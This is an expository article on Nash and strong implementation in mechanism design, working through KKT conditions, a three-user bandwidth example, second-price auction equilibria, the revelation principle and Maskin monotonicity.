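# Nash Implementation and Strong Implementation: When the Equilibria of a Game Match a Planner's Optimum

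## The planner's problem, the game and the conditions for an optimum

Nash implementation is a way of reaching a social goal through a game. A planner, such as a government, an auctioneer or a network manager, wants a particular outcome but lacks the information to identify it. The players have that information but pursue their own interests, so the planner writes rules that lead them to the desired outcome in a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only their own behaviour. Some authors require only that at least one equilibrium give the desired outcome, while strong implementation requires that every equilibrium do so.

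Nash implementation and strong implementation are part of mechanism design, which Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, calls the "engineering" side of economic theory. Most economists try to explain the effects of existing institutions, while a mechanism designer starts with the desired effects and looks for an institution that would produce them. Leonid Hurwicz laid the foundations in the 1960s and 1970s and shared the 2007 Nobel memorial prize in economics with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (Chremos and Malikopoulos, 2022) surveys how engineers have since applied the theory to communication networks, power grids and road traffic. In many of these applications, the goal is to divide a scarce resource to maximize the total value its users get from it.

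### The planner's problem

Suppose that n players share some divisible resources, such as the capacity of the links in a network. Player i receives an amount xᵢ and values it at vᵢ(xᵢ), measured in money. The planner's problem is to

maximise v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

subject to aₖ₁x₁ + aₖ₂x₂ + … + aₖₙxₙ ≤ cₖ for every constraint k, with no xᵢ below zero.

In a network, cₖ is the capacity of link k and aₖᵢ is the amount of that capacity that one unit of player i's traffic uses. The constraints make each player's options depend on what the others do, because capacity that one player uses on a full link is unavailable to the rest.

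Linear constraints can represent public goods, which everyone uses at the same level, as well as capacities. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2018), in *A General Mechanism Design Methodology for Social Utility Maximization with Linear Constraints*, give each player a separate copy of the quantity and impose x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ ≥ x₁, which holds only if all the copies are equal.

Papers usually assume that the valuations are smooth and concave, where concave means that each further unit adds no more value than the one before. If the valuations are strictly concave, so that each further unit adds less, there can be only one optimal allocation.

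The planner knows the constraints, but only player i knows vᵢ. In *A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability*, Garjani, Shokri and Kebriaei (2026) state the same problem for agents whose satisfaction is partly random, and take the valuation to be the average satisfaction at each level of consumption. In their version, the limits on what each agent can use are also private. In one of their applications, drivers of electric vehicles choose a destination and a route through the Sioux Falls road network.

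### Messages, payments and Nash equilibrium

Since the planner cannot see the valuations, the allocation has to depend on something the players do. According to *Popular information*, a page on the Nobel Prize website, Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a system in which players exchange messages with each other or submit them to a central office, and a rule fixed in advance turns those messages into an outcome. Here the outcome is an allocation xᵢ and a payment tᵢ for each player. A positive payment is a tax and a negative one is a subsidy.

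The planner might ask for each player's whole valuation function, which would require players to send and reveal a lot of information. In Garjani and colleagues' mechanism, each player instead submits the quantities it wants and a price per unit for each resource. The planner grants the requested quantities and computes each player's payment from everyone's requests and prices. Players in Sinha and Anastasopoulos's mechanism also submit a demand and some prices, but these are the prices each player thinks everyone else should pay.

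A player's utility is value minus payment:

uᵢ = vᵢ(xᵢ) − tᵢ.

Economists call this form quasi-linear because utility is linear in money but need not be linear in the resource. With this form, payments cancel when the players' utilities are added to the money the planner collects, so the planner's problem includes only total value. The form also implies that a player's willingness to pay for another unit does not depend on how much the player has already paid. This is reasonable for a small bill but less so for one that would take most of a household's income.

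The rules and the utilities together make a game. Write m for the list of all players' messages and m₋ᵢ for the messages of everyone except player i. Then m is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every other message rᵢ that player i could send,

uᵢ(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(rᵢ, m₋ᵢ).

In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) says that one list of strategies "counters" another if each strategy in the first list does best for its player against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a list that counters itself. This definition covers deviations by only one player at a time, so two players might still both gain by changing their messages together. It also does not explain how players who don't know each other's valuations would find such a point. Chremos and Malikopoulos note that the concept assumes complete information, though one can also read an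 equilibrium as the point where a learning process settles.

### The KKT conditions

To find out whether an equilibrium allocation is optimal, one needs a test for optimality. The standard test is the set of Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, or KKT conditions. They attach to each constraint k a number λₖ, its multiplier. For an allocation in which every player receives a positive amount, the conditions are:

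1. Feasibility. The allocation respects every constraint: Σᵢ aₖᵢxᵢ ≤ cₖ for every k.
2. Non-negative multipliers. λₖ ≥ 0 for every k.
3. Complementary slackness. For every k, either the constraint holds with equality or its multiplier is zero: λₖ(Σᵢ aₖᵢxᵢ − cₖ) = 0.
4. Stationarity. Each player's marginal value, the value of a little more of the resource, equals the sum of the multipliers on the constraints that the player uses, weighted by use: vᵢ′(xᵢ) = Σₖ aₖᵢλₖ.

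For a player who receives nothing, the stationarity condition is looser and allows the marginal value at zero to be lower than the right-hand side. Sinha and Anastasopoulos avoid this case by assuming that every player receives something at the optimum. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004) include it in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, which studies users sharing a single link.

The multiplier λₖ can be read as a price for two reasons. First, stationarity is exactly the condition under which a buyer facing a fixed price of λₖ per unit of resource k would stop buying. Second, Boyd and Vandenberghe show in *Convex Optimization* that when the best attainable total value varies smoothly with the constraint, raising cₖ by a small amount raises that total by about λₖ times the amount. If the constraint is not binding, some of the resource is already left over and more of it would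 add nothing to total value, so the multiplier must be zero.

When the valuations are concave and the feasible set is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as every set defined by linear constraints does), the four conditions are sufficient for an optimum. Suppose x satisfies all four conditions and y is any other feasible allocation. By concavity, moving from x to y raises total value by at most the sum of the changes in each player's amount, each multiplied by that player's marginal value at x. By stationarity, this sum equals the sum of the changes in the use of each resource, each multiplied by its λₖ. By complementary slackness, only resources that x uses in full have a positive λₖ, and y cannot use more of those, so the move cannot raise total value.

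This argument needs concavity, because without it an allocation can satisfy all four conditions and still not be optimal. Suppose two users share a capacity of 12 and each values an amount x at x², so that every unit is worth more than the last. The split (6, 6) satisfies the four conditions with a multiplier of 12 and yields a total value of 72, but giving everything to one user yields 144.

Conversely, an optimal allocation is guaranteed to have multipliers that satisfy the conditions only under a further assumption, called a constraint qualification. The best known is Slater's condition, which requires a feasible point that leaves some slack in every inequality. Johari and Tsitsiklis check it with the allocation that gives everyone nothing, which leaves all of a positive capacity unused. Boyd and Vandenberghe add that linear inequalities do not need slack, so every optimal allocation has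 multipliers when the planner's problem has only linear constraints.

With nonlinear constraints, an optimum may have no KKT multipliers. TTIC's *Lecture 5* (2026), a set of notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, gives the example of minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0. The only feasible point is x = 0, so it is optimal. But the slope of x² at zero is zero, so no multiplier on that constraint can offset the objective's slope of 1. If the same restriction is written as the two linear inequalities x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0, a multiplier of 1 on the second offsets it. The optimum is the same in both versions, so the problem comes from how the constraint is written. Someone checking a proof that begins "by the KKT conditions, the optimum satisfies…" should first look for a constraint qualification.

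### The three-user example

Three users share one link. They value an amount x at 10x − x²/2, 8x − x²/2 and 6x − x²/2, so their marginal values are 10 − x, 8 − x and 6 − x. All three valuations are strictly concave and the only shared constraint is linear, so the KKT conditions are necessary and sufficient for an optimum.

Let the capacity be 12. If the users could choose freely at no charge, they would take 10, 8 and 6 units, the amounts at which their marginal values reach zero. These total 24, twice the capacity, so the constraint must bind. Stationarity requires 10 − x₁ = 8 − x₂ = 6 − x₃ = λ, so x₁ = 10 − λ, x₂ = 8 − λ and x₃ = 6 − λ. These sum to 24 − 3λ, which must equal 12, so λ = 4 and the optimal allocation is (6, 4, 2).

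With a capacity of 30, the 24 units that the users want fit on the link with 6 to spare. λ is then 0 by complementary slackness, and each user receives the amount at which their marginal value is zero.

| User | Valuation | Amount, capacity 12 | Value | Amount, capacity 30 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10x − x²/2 | 6 | 42 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 8x − x²/2 | 4 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| 3 | 6x − x²/2 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 18 |
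| Total | | 12 | 76 | 24 | 100 |
| Multiplier | | 4 | | 0 | |

An equal split of the 12 units would produce a total of 72, because it gives user 3 units that user 1 values more. Raising the capacity to 13 increases the best total by 3.8, to about 79.8, and lowering it to 11 reduces the best total by 4.2, to about 71.8. The multiplier of 4, which measures the rate at which the best total changes with capacity, lies between these two amounts.

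In the borderline case where capacity is exactly 24, the constraint holds with equality but its multiplier is zero, because nobody wants another unit. So a positive multiplier implies that a constraint binds, but the converse is false.

The slack case arises only because these users can reach a point where they want no more. Johari and Tsitsiklis assume that utility always increases with the amount received, so in their model the users always fill the link and the price is positive. Sinha and Anastasopoulos do not make this assumption, so their framework allows both cases.

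### What the planner does not know

A planner who knew that the right price was 4 per unit could simply charge it. User 1 would then buy 6 units, user 2 would buy 4 and user 3 would buy 2. But that price was calculated from the three users' valuations, which the planner does not know.

A planner can ask people for the information it lacks, but they may have reason to misreport it. In Maskin's example, an energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Oil is the best choice in one state of the world and gas in the other, and only the consumers know which state they are in. The authority asks both of them, chooses the best fuel for the state they report if they agree, and tosses a coin if they disagree. Alice prefers gas in both states, so she always reports the state in which gas is best. Bob prefers oil in both, so he always reports the other state. The authority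 therefore tosses a coin every time and makes the best choice half the time.

The three users have a similar temptation. Suppose the planner asks for their valuations, solves the problem as if the answers were true, and charges nothing. If the others are honest, user 1 does best to claim a valuation of 16x − x²/2. The planner then computes the allocation (10, 2, 0), which raises user 1's value from 42 to 50 but lowers the true total value from 76 to 64.

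Charging for the resource removes the reason to exaggerate but creates a reason to understate. Suppose the planner charges each user the multiplier computed from the reports. The price formula is correct, but its inputs include each user's own report, so user 1 can lower the price by understating. With an honest report, user 1 gets 6 units at a price of 4 and has a utility of 60 − 18 − 24 = 18. If user 1 reports 7.75x − x²/2 instead, the price falls to 3.25, and user 1 gets 4.5 units and has a utility of 20.25. Total value falls to about 74.3.

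## Deciding whether one good equilibrium is enough

The pricing and reporting rules at the end of the last section fail because honest reporting is not an equilibrium. A planner can often fix this with a better payment rule, but the new game may have several equilibria, some of which may waste the resource. The planner therefore has to decide whether one good equilibrium is enough or whether all of them must be good.

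### Partial, strong and full implementation

Write v for the list of all the players' valuations. Let O(v) be the set of allocations that solve the planner's problem for those valuations, and let E(v) be the set of allocations that the mechanism produces at its Nash equilibria. The mechanism achieves

- partial implementation if, for every v, E(v) and O(v) have at least one allocation in common: E(v) ∩ O(v) ≠ ∅;
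- strong implementation if, for every v, E(v) is not empty and contains only optimal allocations: ∅ ≠ E(v) ⊆ O(v);
- full implementation if, for every v, the two sets are the same: E(v) = O(v).

As long as the planner's problem has a solution, full implementation implies strong implementation, and strong implies partial.

The words "for every v" cover every list of valuations that the planner thinks possible. Without them, a planner could "implement" the optimum of the three-user example by giving the users 6, 4 and 2 units whatever their valuations. The task gets easier as the planner has to allow for fewer lists, as Maskin and Sjostrom note in *Implementation Theory* (2002).

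Some games fail even partial implementation. Sharma and Teneketzis (2012), in *Local public good provisioning in networks*, discuss an earlier model in which each user of a network chooses how much effort to make, bears the cost alone and shares the benefit with their neighbours. No Nash equilibrium of that game maximises total value.

Strong implementation requires an equilibrium to exist because a game with no equilibria has no bad ones and would otherwise qualify. In the "trading post" mechanism, for example, users bid for capacity on each link of a network and receive shares in proportion to their bids. Plaut (2019), in *Optimal Nash Equilibria for Bandwidth Allocation*, points out that the standard version may have no Nash equilibrium when a link has so much capacity that it limits nobody. Each user wants to spend as little as possible on such a link, but a bid of zero buys nothing.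 Plaut adds a special bid to handle this case.

When the optimum is unique, strong and full implementation are equivalent, because the only non-empty subset of a set with one member is the set itself. The optimum is usually unique in the planner's problem with strictly concave valuations. Partial implementation is still weaker, since E(v) may contain other allocations besides the optimum.

Strong and full implementation differ when several outcomes tie for the optimum. Suppose two users share a capacity of 12 and each values every unit at 5. Any split that uses all 12 units yields a total value of 60. A mechanism that always leads these users to (6, 6) satisfies strong implementation at these valuations. Full implementation would also require equilibria that give (12, 0), (0, 12) and every split in between. A planner who cares only about total value gains nothing from these extra equilibria.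 Maskin and Sjostrom observe that strongly implementing a goal amounts to fully implementing a narrower goal that keeps only some of the optima.

None of these definitions depends on the number of equilibria. If the planner asks each player for a comment and then ignores it, every possible comment creates another equilibrium, but the allocation stays the same. A game can also have only one equilibrium that falls short of the optimum. If the planner gives each of the three users 4 units and accepts only the message "yes", the only equilibrium has a total value of 72, although 76 is possible.

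Partial implementation guarantees that some equilibrium is optimal, so if the game also has exactly one equilibrium, every equilibrium is optimal. A proof of uniqueness alone does not show that the equilibrium is optimal. Garjani and colleagues treat the existence and uniqueness of the equilibrium as one goal and its agreement with the optimum as another.

### What authors mean by these terms

Authors have used "implementation" or "Nash implementation" for all three grades. In Maskin's *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999), a mechanism implements a goal if every optimum can arise as a Nash equilibrium and all Nash equilibria are optimal, which is full implementation. Sharma and Teneketzis use "Nash implementation" to mean that all Nash equilibria give optimal solutions of the centralised problem. Garjani and colleagues use the same phrase when the allocation at *a* Nash equilibrium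 is optimal, and "strong Nash implementation" when the allocation at every one is. Their comparison of related work gives every mechanism a tick under "Nash implementation", which by their definition guarantees only that at least one equilibrium is good.

The term "weak implementation" is even more confusing. In Krumke and Thielen's *Strong Implementation of Social Choice Functions in Dominant Strategies*, it requires only one equilibrium to give the desired outcome. In Maskin and Sjostrom's survey, it means that every equilibrium outcome is optimal but some optima may not be equilibrium outcomes. Krumke and Thielen call this "strong" implementation. They also treat "strong" and "full" as synonyms, which is harmless in their setting because their planner wants exactly one outcome for each list of preferences.

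| Source | Some equilibrium is optimal | An equilibrium exists and all are optimal | Equilibrium outcomes and optima are the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maskin (1999) | | | implementation |
| Maskin and Sjostrom | | weak implementation | full implementation |
| Sharma and Teneketzis | | Nash implementation | |
| Plaut | | Nash implementation | |
| Garjani and colleagues | Nash implementation | strong Nash implementation | |
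| Krumke and Thielen | weak implementation | strong or full implementation | the same, as the optimum is unique |

"Strong" can also describe the equilibrium rather than the grade of implementation. In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can change their messages together in a way that benefits every member. Maskin, in *Implementation and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (1978), and Dutta and Sen, in *Implementation under strong equilibrium* (1991), study which goals a planner can implement with this kind of equilibrium.

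Maskin gives a small example that shows the difference between the two meanings of "strong". Two players choose between alternatives a and b, and the outcome is b only if both ask for it. Suppose both prefer b but both ask for a. Neither can get b by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium with the wrong outcome. It is not a strong equilibrium, because both would gain by switching together. The rule therefore implements "b if both prefer it, otherwise a" in strong equilibrium, but it does not strongly implement that goal in Nash equilibrium. When a paper reports a "strong" result, the reader has to check the definition to see whether "strong" describes the equilibrium or the implementation.

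### A second-price auction with good and bad equilibria

A well-known auction shows how much partial and strong implementation can differ. A seller has one indivisible item and two bidders. Bidder 1 values it at 10 and bidder 2 values it at 5. Both submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Total value is highest when bidder 1 gets the item.

If both bid their true values, bidder 1 wins, pays 5 and has a utility of 5. A different winning bid would not change the price, and a losing bid would give up the 5. Bidder 2 could win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 5. So truthful bidding is an efficient Nash equilibrium. It is also a dominant strategy for each bidder, meaning that no other bid does better, whatever the opponent bids. This is because a bidder's own bid decides only whether they win, while the opponent's bid sets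 the price.

Now suppose bidder 1 bids 0 and bidder 2 bids 20. Bidder 2 wins, pays nothing and has a utility of 5, the most it could get. Bidder 1 could win only by bidding more than 20, and would then pay 20 for something worth 10. Neither bidder can gain by changing its bid, so this is also a Nash equilibrium, but total value is 5 instead of 10.

Each bidder wins in infinitely many equilibria. Leaving ties aside, bidder 1 wins in equilibrium whenever bidder 1 bids at least 5, bidder 2 bids at most 10 and bidder 1's bid is higher. Bidder 2 wins in equilibrium whenever bidder 1 bids at most 5 and bidder 2 bids at least 10. The auction therefore achieves partial but not strong implementation.

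The loss can also be much larger than half. If bidder 2 valued the item at 0.01, the bids 0 and 20 would still form an equilibrium, but it would achieve only a thousandth of the possible value. Computer scientists measure such losses by the price of anarchy, the ratio of the best total value to the total value in the worst equilibrium. Strong implementation corresponds to a price of anarchy of 1. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) notes that the ratio can be infinite in a second-price auction, even with a single item.

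Analysts usually remove the bad equilibria by assuming that nobody bids more than the item is worth to them. Bidder 2 then bids at most 5, while every bad equilibrium requires bidder 2 to bid at least 10. *Price of Anarchy for Greedy Auctions* (2009) makes this assumption to exclude what it calls "degenerate" equilibria, in which one bidder makes an enormous bid and the rest bid 0. The assumption has a good justification, because a bid of 20 is safe only as long as bidder 1 bids low. If bidder 1 bid 12, bidder 2 would pay 12 for something worth 5. But this is an assumption about how cautious the bidders are, and the auction's rules still allow the bid of 20.

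Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people will find the good equilibrium. Saijo, Sjostrom and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, cite experiments on second-price auctions and related mechanisms in which very few subjects revealed their true valuations, even though doing so was a dominant strategy. However, Feldman and Shabtai (2020), in *Simultaneous 2nd Price Item Auctions with No-Underbidding*, cite empirical studies in which bidders avoid bidding too little. A bad equilibrium also needs bidder 1 to bid no more than half of the item's value. If people err upwards, bidder 1 is unlikely to bid that low, so the single-item auction is safer than its full list of equilibria suggests.

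This reassurance does not hold when several items are sold at once in separate second-price auctions. Feldman and Shabtai consider bidders who never overbid or underbid and for whom an extra item is worth less the more items they already have. They prove that an equilibrium can still lose up to a third of the best total value.

### Why the revelation principle secures only partial implementation

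Much of mechanism design relies on the revelation principle. It lets a designer looking for a workable mechanism consider only direct mechanisms, in which each player reports their own valuation.

The proof starts from any mechanism and picks one of its equilibria. The planner then builds a new game in which players report their valuations, and the planner sends for each player the message that a player with the reported valuation would have sent in the chosen equilibrium. If a player could gain from a false report in the new game, the same player could have gained in the old game by sending the message of a player with that other valuation, which contradicts the assumption that the old game was in equilibrium. So honesty is an equilibrium of the new game, with the same outcome as before.

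The argument shows that one equilibrium of the old game carries over to the new one, but it does not rule out other equilibria of the new game. *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1979) gives an example in which the conversion creates bad equilibria. In the original game, each of two players has three strategies, and every equilibrium in dominant strategies gives a desirable outcome. The direct version keeps only two strategies for each player, one for each set of preferences the player might have. A false report used to do badly against the opponent's third strategy, but with that strategy gone, it does as well as the truth. If both players send false reports, the outcome is not even Pareto optimal, because another outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody.

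Dasgupta and colleagues do not find this very disturbing. When honesty is one of several dominant strategies, they think it may be reasonable to expect players to be honest. They also prove that the problem disappears if players are never indifferent between two outcomes. But this result covers only equilibria in dominant strategies. In the auction, the bids 0 and 20 form a Nash equilibrium even though neither is dominant.

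When players know each other's valuations, as the usual reading of Nash equilibrium assumes, a player's equilibrium message may depend on everyone's valuations. The proof above therefore no longer works if each player reports only their own valuation. Maskin and Sjostrom describe what happens if the planner instead asks each player to report everyone's valuations and disregards a single dissenter.

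The three-user example shows that having one good equilibrium guarantees little. Suppose the capacity is 12 and the planner charges nothing. If at least two of the three users report the same list of valuations, the planner hands out the allocation that is optimal for that list. Otherwise, nobody receives anything. Honest reporting is an equilibrium with the optimal allocation (6, 4, 2), because no single user can change the result. But suppose all three report a list in which the valuations of users 1 and 3 are swapped. The planner then hands out (2, 4, 6), and total value falls from 76 to 60. This is also an equilibrium, because again no single user can change the result. The same reasoning applies whenever all three users report the same list, even if it is false.

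The same device partially implements any goal, including minimizing total value. So with three or more players who know each other's valuations, a proof that some equilibrium is optimal is almost no evidence of the quality of the rules. When the optimum is unique, strong implementation is possible only for goals that satisfy a condition Maskin calls monotonicity.

The planner can eliminate the false consensus by giving user 1 an extra message. When the other two report the swapped list, user 1 may send a "flag" and receive 6 units for a payment of 20. If user 1's true valuation is 10x − x²/2, the flag gives a utility of 42 − 20 = 22, while going along with the lie gives 2 free units worth only 18, so the false consensus is no longer an equilibrium. If the swapped list were true, user 1 would value x units at 6x − x²/2. The 2 free units would then be worth 10 and the flag would yield 18 −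 20 = −2, so user 1 would not send it.

Thielen and Krumke (2009), in *Complexity of Strong Implementability*, describe the general version of this idea for players who are uncertain about each other's valuations. They prove Mookherjee and Reichelstein's "augmented" revelation principle for mechanisms with payments. It states that if any mechanism strongly implements a goal, then so does one in which players can report their valuations or send additional messages. The direct mechanism in the ordinary revelation principle leaves out such messages because no one sends them in the equilibrium that the proof starts from. A flag must give some player a reason to leave the bad equilibrium without giving anyone a reason to leave the honest one. When payments are available, a goal is strongly implementable exactly when some direct mechanism has an honest equilibrium and, for each of its bad equilibria,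 a flag of this kind. To prevent the flag from becoming part of a new equilibrium, the designer gives another player a "counterflag."

### Choosing between the grades

The main argument for partial implementation is that it allows simple rules. "Report what it is worth to you" is easy to explain, and if honesty is a dominant strategy, players don't need to guess what others will do. Dasgupta and colleagues add that with such a mechanism, the planner doesn't need to understand the players' psychology beyond basic self-interest.

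Partial implementation is also easier to check. Thielen and Krumke note that a computer can decide whether a goal is weakly implementable in time polynomial in the number of possible lists of valuations. For strong implementation, they prove only that the problem can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and they conjecture that it is among the hardest such problems. The designer may have to eliminate exponentially many bad equilibria one by one. For dominant strategies, Krumke and Thielen find that the elimination takes only a polynomial number of steps.

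However, partial implementation relies on the players choosing the equilibrium that the planner intended. In an auction, honesty is at least an obvious strategy to try, but in many mechanisms for dividing resources the players submit quantities and prices, and no message stands out as the honest one. The players may also disagree about which equilibrium is best. In the false consensus above, user 3 receives 6 units worth 18 instead of 2 units worth 10, so user 3 has good reason to want the lie to persist.

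Players may also have no reason to prefer the equilibrium the planner wants. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024) describes two robots that travel back and forth across a small grid. In one equilibrium they never meet, and in another they keep occupying the same square and risk colliding. Each robot earns the same average payoff in both equilibria, so neither has an incentive to choose the safe one.

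Strong implementation removes the need to predict which equilibrium the players will choose, though they must still reach one. It usually requires a richer set of messages. Maskin and Sjostrom present a general-purpose mechanism in which each player announces an outcome, everyone's preferences and a whole number. They explain that such mechanisms show what is possible and are not meant to be realistic.

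For the planner's problem, the messages can be much shorter. Users in Plaut's mechanism submit one bid per link, and agents in Garjani and colleagues' mechanism submit only two numbers per resource. However, the payment rule or the limits on bids become more complicated, so players may find them hard to understand, and it is harder to prove that no bad equilibrium remains.

Maskin (2011) argues in *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design* that the main drawbacks of Nash equilibrium are far less troublesome in mechanism design than in most other applications of game theory. For the problem of multiple equilibria, this is plausible when the planner can add messages and payments that remove the bad ones. It is less plausible for someone who cannot change the existing rules.

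Saijo and colleagues propose "secure implementation" to keep the advantages of honest reporting while ruling out bad equilibria. It requires a mechanism to implement the goal in both dominant strategies and Nash equilibrium. The second-price auction fails because bids such as 0 and 20 can form a Nash equilibrium in which the wrong bidder wins.

A planner can reasonably settle for partial implementation when honesty is a dominant strategy and every bad equilibrium requires bids that people rarely make, as in the single-item auction. The planner should require strong implementation if the good equilibrium depends on players arriving at a particular set of prices, or if some players would do better in a bad equilibrium.

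## Checking that the optimum can be implemented at all

A planner who requires every equilibrium to be optimal should first check whether any mechanism can achieve this. For some goals none can, however many messages the players may send. The planner can check this from the goal alone.

### Maskin monotonicity

The check compares two lists of valuations, v and w. Let a be an optimal outcome for v, where an outcome includes payments if the mechanism uses them. Say that a "falls" between v and w if some player liked another outcome b no more than a under v but likes b more than a under w. A goal is monotonic if every optimal outcome that does not fall remains optimal:

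if a ∈ O(v) and a does not fall between v and w, then a ∈ O(w).

Every fully implementable goal is monotonic. Suppose a mechanism fully implements the goal and a is optimal for v. Then some message profile m is a Nash equilibrium for v and produces a. Under v, each player likes a at least as much as any outcome they can reach by changing only their own message. If a does not fall when v changes to w, the same holds under w. So m is also a Nash equilibrium for w, and a ∈ E(w). Full implementation means that E(w) = O(w), so a is optimal for w.

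King Solomon's goal fails this test. *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Serrano, 2003) uses a version in which Ann and Beth both claim a baby, and Solomon can give it to Ann, give it to Beth, cut it in half or have everyone killed. Each woman most wants the baby for herself. The true mother would rather see the other woman raise it than have it cut in half, but the impostor would not. Suppose Ann is the mother, so giving her the baby is optimal. If Beth were the mother instead, Ann would still like this outcome best, and Beth would rank it higher, above cutting the baby in half. Since the outcome does not fall in either woman's ranking, monotonicity requires it to remain optimal, but Solomon now wants Beth to have the baby. With only these four outcomes, no mechanism can give the baby to its mother in every equilibrium.

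If a stops being optimal, the condition implies that some player now prefers some outcome b to a but did not before. In *Implementation Theory*, Palfrey (1995) calls this player the "test agent" and b the "test alternative". A mechanism can eliminate a bad equilibrium only by letting a test agent obtain a test alternative.

When several outcomes tie for the optimum, a goal that is not monotonic may still be strongly implementable, because the planner can give up some of the optima. In the procedure Maskin and Sjostrom describe, the planner keeps an optimal outcome only if it is also optimal for every other list of valuations under which it has not fallen. If this leaves some list with no outcome, strong implementation is impossible.

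### Maskin's theorem and the integer game

Monotonicity alone does not guarantee that a suitable mechanism exists. Maskin's 1999 paper adds a condition called no veto power, which requires an outcome to be optimal if all players, except possibly one, rank it first. With three or more players, every goal that satisfies both conditions is fully implementable.

The no veto power condition is harmless when there are three or more players and each always wants more of the goods being divided. The condition applies only when all players but one rank the same outcome first, which never happens here because, as Maskin points out in his Nobel lecture, two players cannot both have the biggest share.

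The no-veto-power condition is not necessary for implementation, and it can fail when players have all they want. Suppose the three users share a capacity of 30 and the planner uses no payments. Users 1 and 2 could not do better than the allocation (10, 8, 0), so the condition would require this allocation to be optimal, although user 3 gets nothing and 12 units lie idle. Yet if the planner knows that nobody wants more than 10 units, it can implement the optimum (10, 8, 6) by letting each user take up to 10.

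In 1990, Moore and Repullo found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for Nash implementation. Maskin and Sjostrom attribute the difficulty to what they call "awkward" outcomes. Suppose one player can reach outcome c by deviating from a good equilibrium. Under some other list of valuations, c might be the best outcome that player can reach and everyone else's favourite, but not optimal. Then c would be the outcome of a bad equilibrium, so the mechanism has to keep the player from reaching it. The goal must still pass the monotonicity test when only the remaining outcomes count.

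Payments remove most of this complication. Serrano shows that if the outcome includes something everyone always wants more of, such as money, a goal with three or more players is fully implementable exactly when it is monotonic.

The proof of Maskin's theorem constructs a mechanism that works for any goal satisfying the two conditions. In Serrano's version, every player announces an outcome, a list of everyone's valuations and a whole number that is at least zero. The planner then applies three rules:

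1. If all players announce the same outcome a, the same list v and the number 0, and a is optimal for v, the planner chooses a.
2. If all players but one do this and the dissenter names outcome b, the planner chooses b unless the dissenter would prefer b to a according to v. In that case it chooses a.
3. In every other case, the player with the highest number gets the outcome they named. A fixed order settles ties.

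If everyone announces the true list and the same optimal outcome, a dissenter can obtain only outcomes they like no more than that one. So every optimal outcome is an equilibrium outcome.

Suppose everyone agrees on a false list and on an outcome that is not truly optimal. Monotonicity guarantees a test agent who prefers some outcome b to the agreed one but would not if the false list were true. Rule 2 lets this agent have b, so the false consensus is not an equilibrium.

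The flag in the three-user example works the same way. User 1 breaks the false consensus by naming the allocation (6, 4, 2) and a payment of 20, a combination user 1 would not want if the reported list were true.

Rule 3 handles wider disagreement with an integer game. Whenever rule 2 or rule 3 applies, all players except possibly one can get any outcome they want by naming it along with a high enough number. An equilibrium is therefore possible under these rules only if the outcome is already the favourite of all those players, and the no-veto-power condition then makes it optimal.

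Many economists dislike integer games because, in most disagreements, the players have no best reply. Whatever number one of them names, another can name a higher one. The game has no bad equilibrium in these cases only because this escalation has no end, which is little help in predicting what real people would do. *Implementation in Undominated Strategies* (Jackson, 1992) calls such constructions "tail-chasing". The paper assumes only that players avoid dominated strategies, meaning those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Under this assumption, a planner who can use tail-chasing can implement any goal, subject to a basic condition on preferences, but without tail-chasing, a goal with a single optimum is implementable only if honest reporting would be a dominant strategy.

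A variant replaces the unlimited numbers with numbers from 1 to n and uses their sum to pick the winner. Each player then has a best reply to the others, but several players can each become the winner by changing their own number, so there is still no combination of numbers that they would all keep. The variant does not rule out mixed equilibria, in which players choose at random.

Kartik, Tercieux and Holden observe that in general environments, economists have proved the sufficiency half of Maskin's theorem only with integer games or similar devices, though Serrano notes that specific applications allow more realistic mechanisms. So a goal that passes Maskin's test can be implemented in principle, but the designer still has to find a mechanism that people could use.

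### Value maximisation without payments

Without payments, value maximisation fails the monotonicity test whenever the optimum depends on how strongly players feel. Suppose user 3's valuation doubles from 6x − x²/2 to 12x − x². User 3 still ranks all amounts the same way, and the other two users' valuations have not changed. No outcome has fallen in any user's ranking, so monotonicity requires the old optimum to remain optimal.

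With a capacity of 12, the optimum moves from (6, 4, 2) to (5.2, 3.2, 3.6). User 3's marginal value is now 12 − 2x₃, so stationarity requires 10 − x₁ = 8 − x₂ = 12 − 2x₃ = λ. The amounts sum to 24 − 2.5λ, and setting this equal to 12 gives λ = 4.8.

Doubling user 3's valuation doubles both sides of the inequality that defines a best reply, so every mechanism without payments has the same equilibria before and after the change. No such mechanism can have (6, 4, 2) as its only equilibrium outcome before the change and (5.2, 3.2, 3.6) as its only one after. Serrano proves that, in general, an implementable goal may depend only on how players rank the outcomes, and gives maximising total utility as a famous goal that violates this condition. Allowing lotteries does not help, because doubling a valuation also leaves the player's ranking of lotteries unchanged.

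Partial implementation avoids the problem because it allows bad equilibria. If the planner follows any list that at least two users report, both allocations are equilibrium outcomes in both cases, and the rules don't select the right one.

With a capacity of 30, the doubling leaves the optimum at (10, 8, 6), because user 3 still wants exactly 6 units. The planner needs to compare the strength of the users' wishes only when one user's gain is another's loss.

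### Value maximisation with payments

Payments let players show how strongly they value an outcome. User 3 has 2 units and could get a third by paying 5. This trade would lower user 3's utility from 10 to 8.5 under the original valuation but raise it from 20 to 22 under the doubled one. The old outcome has therefore fallen below the trade in user 3's ranking, so monotonicity no longer requires the old outcome to stay optimal.

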